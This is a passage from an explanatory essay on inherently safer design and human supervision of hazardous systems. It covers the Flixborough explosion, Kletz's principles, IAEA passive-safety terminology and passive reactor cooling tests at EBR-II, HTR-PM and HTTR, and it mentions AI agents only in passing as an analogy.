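# Inherent Safety and Continuing Supervision in High-Risk Automated Systems

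## What is the difference between safety built into a design and safety kept up by control?

Engineers have two broad ways to make a dangerous system safe. They can remove the source of danger from the design, or they can leave it in and keep it under control. A chemical plant that stores no toxic gas cannot release a tankful of it, even if the power fails or an operator makes a mistake. A plant that does store the gas may run for decades without a leak, but only as long as its valves seal, its alarms sound and its operators respond. Both plants may have spotless safety records, so it is impossible to tell from the records alone which one depends on continuing control.

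The same choice arises in designing nuclear reactors, aircraft and industrial machines, and now in designing artificial intelligence (AI) systems that act with little human involvement. People in all these fields use the words "inherent", "passive" and "fail-safe" loosely, although chemical and nuclear engineers have done much to define them precisely.

### Hazards and four kinds of protection

A hazard is a property or condition that can cause harm, such as the toxicity of chlorine when inhaled. Dennis Hendershot, a process safety consultant, used that example in a primer for the engineers' magazine CEP (2012) and explained that the only way to reduce a hazard is to change the material, its amount or the operating conditions. An AI agent's (a system that takes actions through software tools) ability to move money is a hazard in the same sense. Risk combines how likely a hazard is to cause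 harm with how bad the harm would be. A stronger chlorine tank lowers the risk without reducing the hazard.

Protection can be inherent, passive, active or procedural. The British chemical engineer Trevor Kletz explained the first three in *Inherently Safer Plants*, using fire as an example. A water spray is active protection because someone or something has to turn it on, and even then the valves may not open. Fire insulation is passive because it works without being turned on, but it can fall off, or a maintenance crew can remove it and forget to put it back. Using a non-flammable material is inherent protection because it removes the possibility of fire. Procedural protection depends on people following rules, checking or intervening, such as a ban on welding near a vessel.

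The boundaries between these categories are not always clear. Engineers disagree, for example, about whether a vessel strong enough to contain a runaway chemical reaction is inherently safer or merely passive. Hendershot says in CEP that the label hardly matters if the design is appropriate. That seems right for choosing a vessel, but the label matters more when deciding what can safely go unattended, because steel corrodes and the vessel does not make the reaction inside any less violent.

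### Flixborough and the case for having less to leak

Inherently safer design became a subject of its own after an explosion in England. On 1 June 1974, a cloud of cyclohexane vapour ignited at the Nypro works at Flixborough, near Scunthorpe. The explosion killed 28 people on the site, 18 of them in the control room, and damaged 1,821 houses nearby. The works made a raw material for nylon, and one stage of the process passed air through cyclohexane, a liquid much like petrol, in a chain of six pressurised reactors at 155°C.

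In March 1974, one of the six reactors at the Flixborough chemical plant was found to be cracked. Staff removed it and connected the reactors on either side with a bent pipe, which failed about two months later. The pipe was 20 inches across, but the openings it joined were 28 inches. The court of inquiry found that nobody had calculated whether the pipe, or the flexible bellows at either end, would withstand the sideways forces on them (Department of Employment, *The Flixborough disaster*, 1975). The only drawing was in chalk on the workshop floor, and nobody pressure-tested the assembly before fitting it. The post of works engineer was vacant at the time.

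The court concluded that this modification had destroyed the integrity of a well-designed plant. Others have since argued about what set off the failure. According to The Chemical Engineer's *Flixborough 50 Years On*, the industrial chemist Ralph King suggested that water had mixed with hot cyclohexane and vaporised, and tests for Britain's Health and Safety Executive in 2000 confirmed that such mixing produces a sudden rise in pressure.

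Kletz, then a safety adviser at the chemical company ICI, was more interested in why there had been so much to leak. About 94% of the fluid leaving the reactors was still cyclohexane, which the plant had to separate out and recycle. He said this unreacted material was getting a series of "free rides". Because the process was so inefficient, the plant needed a huge stock of hot, flammable liquid. If more had been converted on each pass, the plant could have held less, and the same broken pipe would have produced a smaller cloud. Flavell-While, in *Trevor Kletz*, traces Kletz's idea of inherent safety to this observation. Kletz presented the idea in a 1977 lecture and a 1978 article, both titled "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak". He first wrote "intrinsically safer", then switched to "inherently" because "intrinsically safe" already described certain electrical equipment.

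Kletz accepted large stocks of dangerous material where they were essential, because he thought good design and operation could keep them under control. He complained that designers had never questioned the size of these stocks: "we have accepted whatever inventory was called for by the design". Ten years after Flixborough, a leak of the toxic chemical methyl isocyanate at Bhopal in India showed the same problem. The chemical was an intermediate, a material made at one step and used up at the next, and Kletz observed that storing such materials is often convenient but not essential. Many companies drastically cut their stocks after the leak.

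The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American industry body, now groups the methods under four verbs:

- Substitute: use a less hazardous material or reaction. Waterworks can adjust the acidity of drinking water with carbon dioxide instead of sulphuric acid. Nobody can overdose the water, because the excess gas will not dissolve.
- Minimise: keep less of the hazardous material. Some fine-chemical plants make phosgene, a very toxic gas, on the spot as they consume it, which spares them from transporting and storing it in bulk.
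- Moderate: use the material in a milder form or under milder conditions. Loading a vessel with pellets instead of fine powder makes a dust explosion less likely.
- Simplify: leave out what the process can do without. If liquid flows into a vessel by gravity, the plant needs no pump there, and a pump is a place where leaks start.

The carbon dioxide example comes from Kletz, and the others come from Murphy and Ackroyd's *Flixborough 50 Years On*. Murphy and Ackroyd also warn that reducing one hazard often increases another. For example, a solvent with a lower boiling point helps hold back a runaway reaction but gives off more flammable vapour.

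The Flixborough court had reached a similar view of where to spend money. Witnesses had proposed automatic cut-off valves and emergency dump tanks. The court thought these might help in some plants, but that in others the added complexity might create more dangers than it removed. It suggested that in many cases making the original plant safer would give a better return. It also warned that "no plant can be made absolutely safe", which applies to every method described here. The court reasoned that people who forget this come to treat a plant that meets the current rules as absolutely safe, and grow less alert.

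### How nuclear engineers fixed the terms

By the late 1980s, designers of new reactors were using "passive" and "inherent" freely, mostly without defining them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gathered specialists to settle the vocabulary. Drawing on Kletz's work, they produced *Safety related terms for advanced nuclear plants* (1991), which engineers usually cite as TECDOC-626. They applied a "sanity test" that ruled out any definition under which Three Mile Island or Chernobyl could have been called inherently safe, given what was known before the accidents.

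TECDOC-626 defines inherent, or intrinsic, safety as safety achieved by eliminating a specified hazard through the choice of material and design concept. The safety is absolute, but only for that hazard. For example, a plant with nothing combustible in it is inherently safe against fire, whatever else happens during an accident. A power reactor has several hazards. It contains radioactive products that keep giving off heat after shutdown, has excess reactivity that could drive a power surge, and can release energy through high temperatures, high pressures and chemical reactions. A designer would have to eliminate all of these hazards before calling the whole plant "inherently safe". TECDOC-626 considers this impossible at practical sizes and advises against using the phrase without qualification.

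The IAEA's definition is stricter than the chemical engineers' usage. Hendershot counts a greatly reduced hazard as inherent protection, whereas the IAEA counts only an eliminated one. A plant that holds a tenth as much cyclohexane as another is inherently safer with respect to that hazard, but it is not inherently safe. The strict definition offers certainty, but few hazards can be eliminated entirely, and the certainty lasts only as long as the design choice behind it. For example, a contractor who brings drums of solvent into a plant with nothing combustible in it reintroduces the fire hazard.

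Where a hazard remains, designers add systems to prevent or contain accidents, and any of these can fail. A passive system relies on natural laws, the properties of materials and stored energy, so a power cut or an inattentive operator will not disable it, but it can still break or be sabotaged. An active system is not always the worse choice, because variable controls allow much more precise action. The drafters thought this precision might be particularly desirable when staff are managing an accident.

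A component can be called fail-safe only with respect to a specified failure, and only if that failure leads directly to a safe condition. Having a backup that takes over does not count. At Flixborough, the fail-safe position of the automatic valve controlling the steam that heated the process was closed, so a failure to that position cut off the steam. The valve did not protect against a ruptured pipe.

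The IAEA also discouraged the phrase "walkaway safe", which some designers had used for plants that could remain safe on their own after an accident. The designers never meant that staff could actually leave, but the public might well take it that way. The IAEA recommended stating a grace period instead, which is the time after an incident during which a safety function holds without any human action. To calculate one, an analyst has to specify which accidents it covers and how much radiation may escape in the meantime. Unlike "walkaway safe", a claim such as "seventy-two hours without operator action, for these accidents and within this dose limit" can be checked by an engineer. Operators of a few reactors have tested such claims by deliberately cutting off cooling.

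The IAEA's *Terms for Describing Advanced Nuclear Power Plants* (2023) still discourages the terms "walk away safe" and, when used without qualification, "inherently safe". It describes the 1991 document as the most common reference for classifying passive systems.

### Degrees of passivity

When something goes wrong, a safety system needs a cue to start, a force to move it from its normal state to its protective one, and a means of continuing to operate. TECDOC-626 calls a system passive when it supplies all three itself. Because real equipment does this to varying degrees, the report sets out four categories.

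| Category | What moves | What starts the safety function |
|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing, apart from unavoidable effects such as thermal expansion | Nothing has to start it; the protection is already in place |
| B | Liquid or gas, but no mechanical parts | Temperature and pressure conditions in the plant |
| C | Mechanical parts, with or without moving fluid | Forces from the process itself, such as pressure on a valve |
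| D | Fluid or parts, as in the other categories | An outside signal, with energy from a store such as a battery |

Fuel cladding, the sealed tube around nuclear fuel, belongs in category A. It holds radioactive material in simply by being there.

A cooling system that works by natural circulation in a pool of water falls into category B. Hot water from the reactor rises because it is lighter, gives up its heat through a heat exchanger in the pool, and sinks back to be heated again. The system needs no pump, but it does need the right layout. Kletz pointed out that at Three Mile Island the reactor core sat only a little below the steam generators and that loops in the pipes filled with steam, which blocked the circulation. In newer layouts, he wrote, convection could remove a quarter of the heat produced at full power, while a reactor usually gives off roughly 6% after shutdown. He also described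 a plant that copied an older one but had floors ten feet apart instead of eight, which was enough to stop the convection.

A check valve, which lets fluid through in one direction only, is a category C device. The pressure of the fluid opens and closes it. This classification caused an argument among the drafters. An early version had defined "passive" as having no moving parts, with a footnote of exceptions. Everyone could accept rupture discs, which burst at a set pressure, but some members balked at check valves because they doubted that the valves were reliable enough. The group eventually decided that the word should describe how a device operates and leave reliability as a separate question. I<br>

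A gravity-fed cooling system that starts when a battery-powered valve opens is in category D. Once the valve is open, water runs down from a raised tank without further help, but opening the valve requires a signal and a charged battery. The IAEA called this "passive execution/active initiation" and attached conditions: the energy must come from a stored source, the valve must make a single movement, and a person may not start the system. The IAEA's 2023 definition describes a passive system as "automatically or manually initiated", so a system called passive may now need a person to start it.

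### What the person does when control is automatic

Many hazards stay in the system, where automatic equipment controls them under human supervision. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied this arrangement as supervisory control. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, compared it to managing staff. A manager gives general directions, and subordinates turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. In supervisory control, a computer takes the subordinates' place, reading the sensors and making continual small corrections while the person sets goals and makes occasional adjustments.

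In *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, Sheridan (1984) divided the machinery into two levels. One computer interacts with the human supervisor, and one or more others run the physical tasks. A single supervisor may therefore be responsible for many automatic processes at once.

The supervisor's work follows a cycle of five steps. The supervisor plans what the system should do, instructs the computer, monitors how it carries out the instructions, intervenes when necessary, and learns from the experience to plan better. Monitoring and small adjustments follow each other closely, while the supervisor uses lessons to revise plans only at long intervals. In *Automation*, Sheridan later listed diagnosing problems as a separate step before intervening.

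The start-up procedure at the Flixborough plant is a good example of safety kept up by control. Technicians brought the cyclohexane up to a target temperature and pressure, set valves to hold them automatically, and watched. At least one technician would let the pressure climb above its working level, then have certain valves opened by hand to vent the excess, repeating this as needed. The court saw no danger in this practice in the plant as originally designed, because safety valves would release any serious excess. The plant also had an automatic system that flooded the reactors with nitrogen if the oxygen level in the waste gas rose too high. Staff could disable it by setting a timer in the control room to zero.

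Sheridan and Hennessy's examples of supervisory control range from a lift operator who sees a late passenger and presses the "door open" button to the operators of a nuclear power plant. In the plant, electronic systems trigger the emergency response to extreme faults, while people take the follow-up actions and handle milder faults entirely by themselves. The usual belief in 1984 was that humans coped with non-routine situations far better than any automatic controller, partly because nobody could write down the equations and goals for such situations in advance.

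This kind of supervision works only if there is time to act. At Flixborough, the court found, nobody involved in the design or construction had envisaged a major disaster happening instantaneously, and the people in the control room had no chance to correct anything. Removing the hazard would avoid that problem, but this is not always possible. Hendershot's example in CEP is petrol, which is useful and dangerous because it burns. A refinery can hold less of it at any moment, but must still make a flammable product. It is therefore important to distinguish hazards that designers can remove altogether from those that someone must keep watching for as long as the system runs.

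## Have reactors been shown to stay safe with no one acting?

Tests have shown that a few reactors stay safe in some accidents with no one acting. Engineers in the United States, China and Japan have deliberately cut off the cooling of working reactors, and the reactors did not overheat even though nobody intervened. In the American and Japanese tests, the control rods that normally stop a reactor also stayed where they were. These tests are the strongest evidence that designers can build safety into a powerful machine. But the engineers prepared each test with great care, and their preparations limit how widely the results apply.

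### Where a reactor's heat comes from

A reactor gets most of its heat from fission, the splitting of heavy atoms such as uranium. Each split releases neutrons, some of which split further atoms. When each fission leads on average to exactly one more, the chain reaction holds steady and engineers call the reactor critical. Reactivity measures how far the reaction is from that balance. If reactivity is positive, power rises, and if it is negative, power falls. Engineers often measure reactivity in a unit called the dollar. At one dollar, power rises too fast for any control rod to stop it. The calculations below involve less than a third of a dollar.

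Operators adjust reactivity by moving control rods, most of which contain a material that absorbs neutrons. In an emergency, an operator or an automatic system inserts the rods rapidly, which engineers call a scram. A scram quickly ends the chain reaction, but the radioactive fragments left by fission continue to give off decay heat after the rods are in.

*Benchmark Specifications and Data Requirements for EBR-II Shutdown Heat Removal Tests* (Sumner and Wei, 2012) gives figures for a 1984 test on a small American reactor. Staff inserted the control rods and cut power to the pumps at the same moment. Fission power fell from 54 MW to 8 MW in one second and to under 1 MW in a minute. Decay heat, which Sumner and Wei calculated from a standard formula, started at about 3.4 MW. After fifteen minutes it was still 0.6 MW and made up nearly all the remaining heat. A large power station would still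 be producing tens of megawatts of decay heat at that point. Decay heat melted reactor cores at Fukushima in 2011, after the chain reactions had stopped.

For a reactor to survive without help, the chain reaction has to die down and the decay heat has to escape. Negative reactivity feedback, in which reactivity drops as the core's temperature rises, can make the chain reaction die down. One cause is thermal expansion. Hot metal swells, the fuel spreads out slightly, and more neutrons leak away without splitting anything. Power then falls with no sensor, signal or motor involved. The effect also works in reverse, so a core that cools gains reactivity and its power rises.

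### EBR-II: two tests in one day

Experimental Breeder Reactor II (EBR-II) was a small power station in Idaho that Argonne National Laboratory ran for the US Department of Energy. It produced up to 62.5 MW of heat and about 20 MW of electricity. The core, the main pumps and a heat exchanger sat in a large tank of liquid sodium. The pumps pushed sodium through the core, and the heat exchanger passed the heat to a secondary sodium loop, which carried it to the steam plant.

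On 3 April 1986, Argonne's staff put EBR-II through two accidents from full power without a scram, in front of an international audience of reactor specialists. Planchon, Golden and colleagues (1987) describe both in *Results and Implications of the EBR-II Inherent Safety Demonstration Tests*.

The loss-of-flow test simulated a complete loss of mains power. With the reactor at 60 MW, staff cut the electricity to the main pumps, which slowed to a stop in about 95 seconds. A small auxiliary pump kept running on its battery. Staff had bypassed the signals that would normally have triggered a scram. As the flow fell, the sodium in the core grew hotter, the core expanded and fission declined. *Plant Inherent Control Testing in EBR-II* (Chang, Mohr and colleagues) reports that core temperatures peaked after about 90 seconds and then fell much lower. No person or automatic system intervened until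 staff scrammed the reactor at the end of the test.

In the loss-of-heat-sink test, the main pumps kept running but the reactor lost its normal means of removing heat. Staff stopped the pump in the secondary loop and reversed its voltage to prevent natural circulation of the sodium. They also blocked the emergency coolers from opening automatically. Sodium therefore returned to the core hotter, and the grid supporting the fuel expanded along with other parts of the core. Fission power fell towards zero. The temperature at the top of the core never rose above its normal full-power value, and the ordinary scram functions, which staff had left on, did not trip.

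A short sum predicts how much the returning sodium had to warm up. When a reactor goes from full power to zero, its fuel cools, and the cooling gives back some reactivity. In EBR-II this came to 0.30 dollars, so the warmer sodium had to take away the same amount before fission would stop. Each extra degree Fahrenheit at the core inlet took away 0.004 dollars:

0.30 ÷ 0.004 = 75°F, or about 42°C

Planchon and colleagues also print the inlet figure as 0.0022 dollars per degree Celsius, but this is a conversion error. A Celsius degree is 1.8 times as large as a Fahrenheit degree, so the figure should be about 0.0072. Chang and colleagues give about 0.007, and report that fission power approached zero with the inlet about 45°C above its starting temperature. The safety claim rests on a simple calculation, which a full-power test supports.

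The result depended heavily on the fuel. EBR-II burned a uranium alloy, which conducts heat so well that the fuel was not much hotter than the sodium around it. The fuel therefore added little reactivity as the power fell and it cooled. Most power reactors use uranium oxide, a ceramic that conducts heat poorly and runs much hotter inside. In a sodium reactor, oxide fuel adds more reactivity as the power falls, so the coolant has to become much hotter to cancel it. Planchon and colleagues expected such a reactor to respond much less favourably to both accidents. Sodium cooling alone therefore does not ensure EBR-II's behaviour, but designers can help to provide it by choosing metal fuel.

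### What the EBR-II staff had to arrange

If the pumps stop too quickly in a loss-of-flow accident, the core heats up before fission has had time to decline. Before each test, Argonne's staff predicted the peak temperature of the fuel cladding. The figures below are for three full-power tests and include an allowance for uncertainty.

| Time for main pumps to stop | Auxiliary pump | Predicted peak cladding temperature |
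|---|---|---|
| 600 seconds | Off | 604°C |
| 300 seconds | Off | 672°C |
| 95 seconds | On battery | 802°C |

Both the run-down time and the auxiliary pump's setting differed, but the trend is still clear. Planchon and colleagues regarded run-down time as a design choice that could keep temperatures within limits.

The predicted temperature for the 95-second run-down was 802°C, well above EBR-II's normal limit of 715°C for foreseeable upsets, so the staff had to justify a higher limit before going ahead. They heated fuel in furnaces to measure how long it lasted at a given temperature, then ran a deliberately hot fuel assembly inside EBR-II until its cladding failed. The failure released fission gas harmlessly and showed that the furnace-based estimates were conservative. The core could tolerate the predicted temperature for the short time the test required, even though that temperature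 exceeded the normal limit.

Even the 95 seconds depended on new equipment. Each main pump drew its electricity from a motor-generator, a heavy spinning machine. Upgraded controllers kept the motor-generator connected to the pump after the mains power went off, so its momentum kept the pump turning. The clutch that managed this energy still had its own power supply. Planchon and colleagues wrote that the tests would have been impossible with the old controllers or manual control. In a new plant, designers could lengthen the run-down with heavier rotating parts, which would need no controller.

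The analysis showed that if the pumps had stopped abruptly at low power, feedback alone would have kept temperatures within limits, but at higher power the reactor would have needed a scram. The staff therefore installed an over-temperature scram based on readings from an instrumented fuel assembly. For the most demanding tests, they added a computer that would drop a control rod if the pumps slowed too fast.

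They also switched off the motors that moved the control rods. A rod accidentally moving out of the core could easily have added more reactivity than the feedback removed, and the usual protection against this would not have worked at low power and flow. Switching off the motors prevented this and left the scram available.

The staff prepared just as thoroughly. The nineteen loss-of-flow tests began at about 17% of full power in May 1985 and moved to higher power from there. After each test, the staff compared measurements with predictions and resolved any differences before continuing. They followed detailed written procedures that they had rehearsed by walking through the plant.

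Thermal expansion shut the reactor down, not these precautions, so the result can fairly be called a demonstration of built-in safety. But the precautions indicate its limits. EBR-II could withstand a loss of heat sink or a gradual loss of flow, but the staff did not trust feedback alone to handle a sudden pump stop at full power or a runaway control rod. Planchon and colleagues kept their main conclusion within these limits, saying that designers could make such plants inherently safe for "severe undercooling accidents".

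To limit the harm a runaway rod could do, Chang and colleagues proposed controlling power by changing the flow of sodium, so that the rods would need to hold less reactivity. They planned to take EBR-II between 40% and 100% power with the rod motors off. Later tests raised and lowered the power by changing the flows of secondary sodium and feedwater, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *SAS4A/SASSYS-1 Validation with EBR-II Tests Performed During the SHRT Testing Program*.

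This approach has its own hazard, because feedback can raise the power as well as lower it. If a faulty controller sent too much sodium round the secondary loop, colder sodium would enter the core and the power would rise. Chang and colleagues found this to be the most severe of the controller failures they examined. At low power and flow, it could overheat the reactor if a temperature-triggered scram also failed. They thought this very unlikely, and slow enough for operators to intervene, so this way of relying less on rods still depended on human supervision.

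The EBR-II measurements remain a sound basis for design. Argonne's engineers have since simulated a selection of the tests with modern software, and the results agreed well with the measured flow, power and temperature. *SAS4A/SASSYS-1 Validation with FFTF Tests* (Thomas, Sumner and Moisseytsev, 2025) describes similar trials at another American sodium test reactor, including thirteen loss-of-flow tests without a scram.

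### HTR-PM: removing decay heat at commercial scale

EBR-II was a small experimental plant. In 2023 Chinese engineers ran a similar test on a plant meant for commercial use, the HTR-PM at Shidao Bay in Shandong province. It has two reactors that drive one steam turbine. Helium cools the reactors, and graphite slows the neutrons, which makes the neutrons more likely to cause fission.

The fuel comes in graphite spheres 6 cm across, piled in the reactor vessel. Each sphere contains about 12,000 uranium particles, each coated with carbon and silicon carbide. The coatings hold in the radioactive products up to at least 1,620°C.

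The other main safety feature is that the core produces little heat for its size. Power Magazine's *Nuclear Milestone* gives its power density as about 3.2 MW per cubic metre, roughly a thirtieth of that of a common type of water-cooled reactor. After a shutdown, decay heat can spread through the graphite and out through the vessel wall by conduction, radiation and natural circulation. The plant has no emergency core cooling system. *Preparation, conduct, and experimental results of the AVR loss-of-coolant accident simulation test* describes an earlier simulated loss of coolant without emergency cooling at Germany's much smaller AVR reactor, but nobody had tried it at this scale.

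Engineers from Tsinghua University tested one HTR-PM reactor on 23 August 2023 and the other on 1 September, each while it was producing 200 MW of heat. They switched off the power to the helium circulator and the feedwater pump, then monitored temperatures for 50 hours. Decay heat just after shutdown is typically about 6% of a reactor's thermal power, so it would have started at about 12 MW. Duckett reports in *Chinese nuclear reactor completes world-first passive cooling test* that temperatures rose to about 900°C, far below the fuel's limit, then dropped and levelled off.

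These tests demonstrated only half of what EBR-II did, because the loss of cooling triggered a scram that inserted the control rods. GRS's *The pebble bed reactor at the Shidaowan nuclear power plant*, an assessment by a German nuclear safety organisation, attributes the fall in reactivity to both the rods and the core's strong negative feedback. The tests therefore showed that decay heat can escape from a reactor of this size without powered cooling, but not that the chain reaction would have died down without the rods.

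In *Featured article on Nature Communications*, a statement from the Tsinghua institute that ran the tests, Dong (2025) calls the tests the first confirmation that inherently safe reactors exist at commercial scale. GRS instead considers the HTR-PM a reactor with inherently safe characteristics, citing the IAEA's 1991 advice against calling a whole reactor inherently safe. GRS has the stronger argument, because the tests covered only a loss of cooling.

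Water is one of the remaining hazards. The steam side of the plant runs at a higher pressure than the helium side, so a leak in the steam generator could push water or steam into the core. The water would raise reactivity, corrode the graphite and open the safety valves on the helium circuit. The designers placed the steam generator lower than the reactor and added ways to isolate it and to relieve pressure on the steam side. The isolation and pressure relief are ordinary added safeguards, and they can fail.

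Air leaking in could also corrode the graphite and do considerable damage. GRS considers this relatively unlikely, because a significant early inflow would require two simultaneous leaks, creating a draught like a chimney's. The HTR-PM also lacks the pressure-tight containment building of an ordinary water-cooled plant. It relies mainly on the particle coatings to hold in radioactive material, with filters for the small amounts that escape.

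The low power density also makes the electricity more expensive. According to the Chinese researchers, electricity from the HTR-PM costs about 20% more than electricity from ordinary water-cooled plants. Dong explains that designers usually limit reactors of this kind to about 200 MW of heat to preserve their safety characteristics, and connect several to shared equipment to get more output. Each small reactor loses its decay heat more easily, but the connected reactors affect one another, so the plant needs more active control in everyday operation, including an automatic system to coordinate them. In March 2025 the Tsinghua team published tests in which that system kept the plant stable through a turbine trip and a reactor scram.

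### HTTR: no rods and no forced cooling

Like the HTR-PM, Japan's High Temperature Engineering Test Reactor (HTTR) uses helium coolant, graphite and coated fuel particles. It is much smaller, at 30 MW of heat, and its fuel sits in stacked graphite blocks. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA) has used it to test a loss of cooling with the control rods held still, which the HTR-PM tests did not cover.

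Between 2002 and 2006, JAEA also deliberately pulled control rods out of the running reactor, a version of the accident that the EBR-II staff took such care to prevent. *Achievement of Safety Demonstration Tests Using HTTR* (Nagasumi, Hasegawa et al., 2025) describes a series at 80% power in which operators withdrew the central pair of rods by 20 to 40 mm. Power rose at once, peaked, and settled somewhat above its starting level as the hotter core lost reactivity. Pulling the rods faster produced a higher peak, because the massive graphite core took time to warm up. The tests moved only one of the sixteen pairs of rods, and only a short distance, so they provide little evidence about a larger withdrawal.

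The hardest test of the chain reaction took place in March 2024. Operators stopped all three helium circulators while the HTTR was running at its full 30 MW, and they did not move the control rods. Power fell below 1% of full power in about 13 minutes and stayed there for hours before the chain reaction started up again by itself.

The restart was expected. The core had been cooling, which added reactivity, and JAEA's *Experiment to Demonstrate That HTGR Stabilizes the Safety State* (2025) explains that xenon, a neutron-absorbing gas produced by fission, had also been disappearing. About 14 hours into the test, the reactor became critical again. Its power reached about 2.5% and then settled near 1.2%, or 0.36 MW, slightly above the analysts' prediction of under 1%. Without its rods, the HTTR restarted and stabilized at a low power where it lost heat as fast as it produced it, which is safe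 as long as the heat keeps escaping.

During this test, water-cooled panels around the reactor vessel kept running and helped remove the heat. They removed about 0.7 MW, more than the chain reaction was producing. The vessel's surface cooled from the start and never approached its 440°C limit. JAEA estimated from analysis, not direct measurement, that the fuel was at about 800°C once conditions had settled, compared with a design limit of 1,600°C.

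Staff had also changed the scram settings to let the test run. They altered the trip for high coolant temperature and set a 17-hour delay on two others that the loss of flow would have triggered. An operator inserted the rods by hand after sixteen and a half hours. Nagasumi and colleagues expected the core to warm slowly if the test went on beyond 17 hours, but not to exceed 1,600°C. The longest grace period observed for this accident is therefore sixteen and a half hours, with the panels running, and claims of a longer one are based on calculation.

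JAEA has also tested the reactor with the panels off, but at lower power. In January 2022 it stopped the helium circulators and the vessel cooling together, with the HTTR at 9 MW and the rods again unable to move. The reactor became critical again and then stabilised, according to *LOFC*, the project page of the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), which coordinates the tests. JAEA ran the project's remaining test in 2010, at 9 MW with the vessel cooling on.

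No test in the project combined full power with the loss of the panels, so predictions of how the HTTR would behave in that case rely on computer models. *NEA HTTR LOFC Project Test#3 Benchmark Results* (Kile, Balestra and Strydom, 2024) compares one such model with the 2022 data. The agency has extended the project to March 2027 so that its members can check their models against one of the tests.

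## Is a design safe in itself, or only against named hazards in a given setting?

A design is safe only against named hazards in a given setting, as engineers who promote inherently safer design readily admit. The EBR-II tests, for example, did not cover a runaway control rod. On this view, "intrinsically safe" simplifies a fuller claim that would name the hazard, the alternative design, the place and the people at risk. Changing any one of these can reverse the conclusion. Defenders of inherent safety accept nearly all of this, but argue that removing a hazard is still usually better than guarding against it.

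### The 2010 definition

After the attacks of September 2001, American journalists took up inherently safer design as a defence against terrorism, since a plant with no toxic gas gives an attacker none to release. The US Department of Homeland Security was interested for the same reason, and in 2010 it asked the Center for Chemical Process Safety for a scientific definition. The National Research Council's *The Concepts of Inherently Safer Processes and Assessment* (2012) reprints a summary. Under this definition, engineers may call a technology inherently safer only in comparison with another, and they must describe the hazards considered, their location, and the population they could affect.

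Whether a design is inherently safer depends on the hazard, because every material has several. In *Inherently Safer Design*, Hendershot (2004) gives the example of water-based latex paint, which is inherently safer than solvent-based paint with respect to fire and solvent toxicity. But because latex paint is less toxic, microorganisms may grow in it, which can spoil the paint and endanger the user. Manufacturers can add a biocide, but Hendershot classes this as procedural protection because someone has to remember to add it. He later wrote in CEP that he thought it unlikely that any technology would ever be inherently safer for all possible hazards.

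Which design is safer also depends on where it is used. A bungalow is inherently safer than a two-storey house if the hazard is falling downstairs. In an area that often floods, the two-storey house may be safer (Mary Kay O'Connor Process Safety Center, *Challenges in Implementing Inherent Safety Principles in New and Existing Chemical Processes*, 2002). The same reasoning applies when a company moves a chemical process to another site.

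Correctly judging one design inherently safer than another does not establish how much risk remains. Training slides by Sandia National Laboratories (2012) include the definition's warning that an inherently safer technology may still not be safe enough for society, along with the point that "inherently safer" does not necessarily mean lower risk. In an exercise from the slides, students compare crossing a country by land and by airliner. An airliner carries fuel and passengers at 970 km/h, more than 10 km above the ground, so it has far more energy to control than a car does. Yet commercial flying kills far fewer people per kilometre than driving, because airlines, manufacturers and air traffic controllers manage those hazards well.

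### Refrigerants

Early refrigerators used ammonia, which is toxic and flammable, light hydrocarbons, which burn, or sulphur dioxide, which is toxic and corrosive. In the 1930s manufacturers introduced chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) to remove these hazards. CFCs do not burn and are barely toxic, so anyone checking for fire and poisoning would have called this an excellent substitution.

Decades later, scientists discovered that CFCs damage the ozone layer, which shields life on the ground from ultraviolet light. The stability that made CFCs harmless in a kitchen also lets them survive long enough to drift into the upper atmosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them up and releases chlorine that destroys ozone. Governments agreed to phase them out.

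A CFC refrigerator was as safe for the household after this discovery as before it. Engineers changed their verdict because they now had to consider another hazard, which put nearly everyone at risk rather than only the people near the refrigerator. Some manufacturers have since gone back to isobutane, a flammable hydrocarbon, in home refrigerators that need as little as 120 grams of it. Hendershot considers this a good example of combining minimisation and substitution.

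The Mary Kay O'Connor Process Safety Center draws on the CFC case to call inherent safety a "dynamic, subjective, and holistic concept". "Subjective" is too strong for some aspects of inherent safety, because whether a gas burns is a matter of fact. But the case does show that, whatever definition is used, an engineer can compare two designs only for the hazards that somebody has discovered.

### Moving the risk somewhere else

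Keeping a smaller stock, as Kletz advises, can move risk onto roads and railways, because a plant that uses the same amount each year needs more deliveries. Hendershot's *A New Spin on Safety* describes replacing a 50,000-gallon tank with a 5,000-gallon one. The plant would probably switch from large rail cars to smaller truckloads, and its operators would have to load and unload more often.

The O'Connor Center considers a plant that makes this switch and triples the number of shipments. Part of the stock is now on the road between the supplier and the plant, and no longer appears in the plant's inventory figures. The Center concludes that in this case it would be inherently safer to keep the large stock inside the plant and control it well. The answer might be different for a plant with a short private road to its supplier.

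Which design is safer can depend on who is at risk. Suppose a plant can take chlorine either in one-ton cylinders or from a 90-ton rail car. Someone living a couple of miles away would prefer the cylinders, because even the complete failure of one would probably not affect the town. The operators would prefer the rail car, because cylinders would require them to connect and disconnect ninety containers instead of one, and a leak too small to reach the town could still injure them. Hendershot says both groups are right. Engineers can estimate how likely each kind of leak is and how far the gas would spread, but deciding how much weight to give each group is a value judgement.

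Keeping less hazardous material on hand can also leave less time to respond to a fault. Hendershot compares two reactors for nitration, a reaction with nitric acid that gives off a lot of heat. One holds 20 cubic metres and works in batches, while the other runs continuously and holds half a cubic metre, a fortieth as much material to burn or explode. But if the organic feed to the small reactor stops while nitric acid keeps flowing, its contents become unstable, and essentially detonable, in about three minutes. The same fault would change the mixture in the large reactor much more slowly. An operator of the small reactor would face a smaller explosion but have less chance of preventing it.

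Some reductions avoid the trade-off. One company that used ethylene oxide, which is toxic and highly flammable, built its new plant next to the supplier's and took the chemical by pipeline. This eliminated both the large storage tank and the shipments.

### Methyl isocyanate at the Bayer plant

In 2008 an explosion at Bayer CropScience's pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, killed two employees. Debris hit the shield around a tank of methyl isocyanate (MIC), the chemical that leaked at Bhopal. The tank survived, but the US Chemical Safety Board found that debris could have struck a vent pipe and released MIC. No other site in the country stored large quantities of it.

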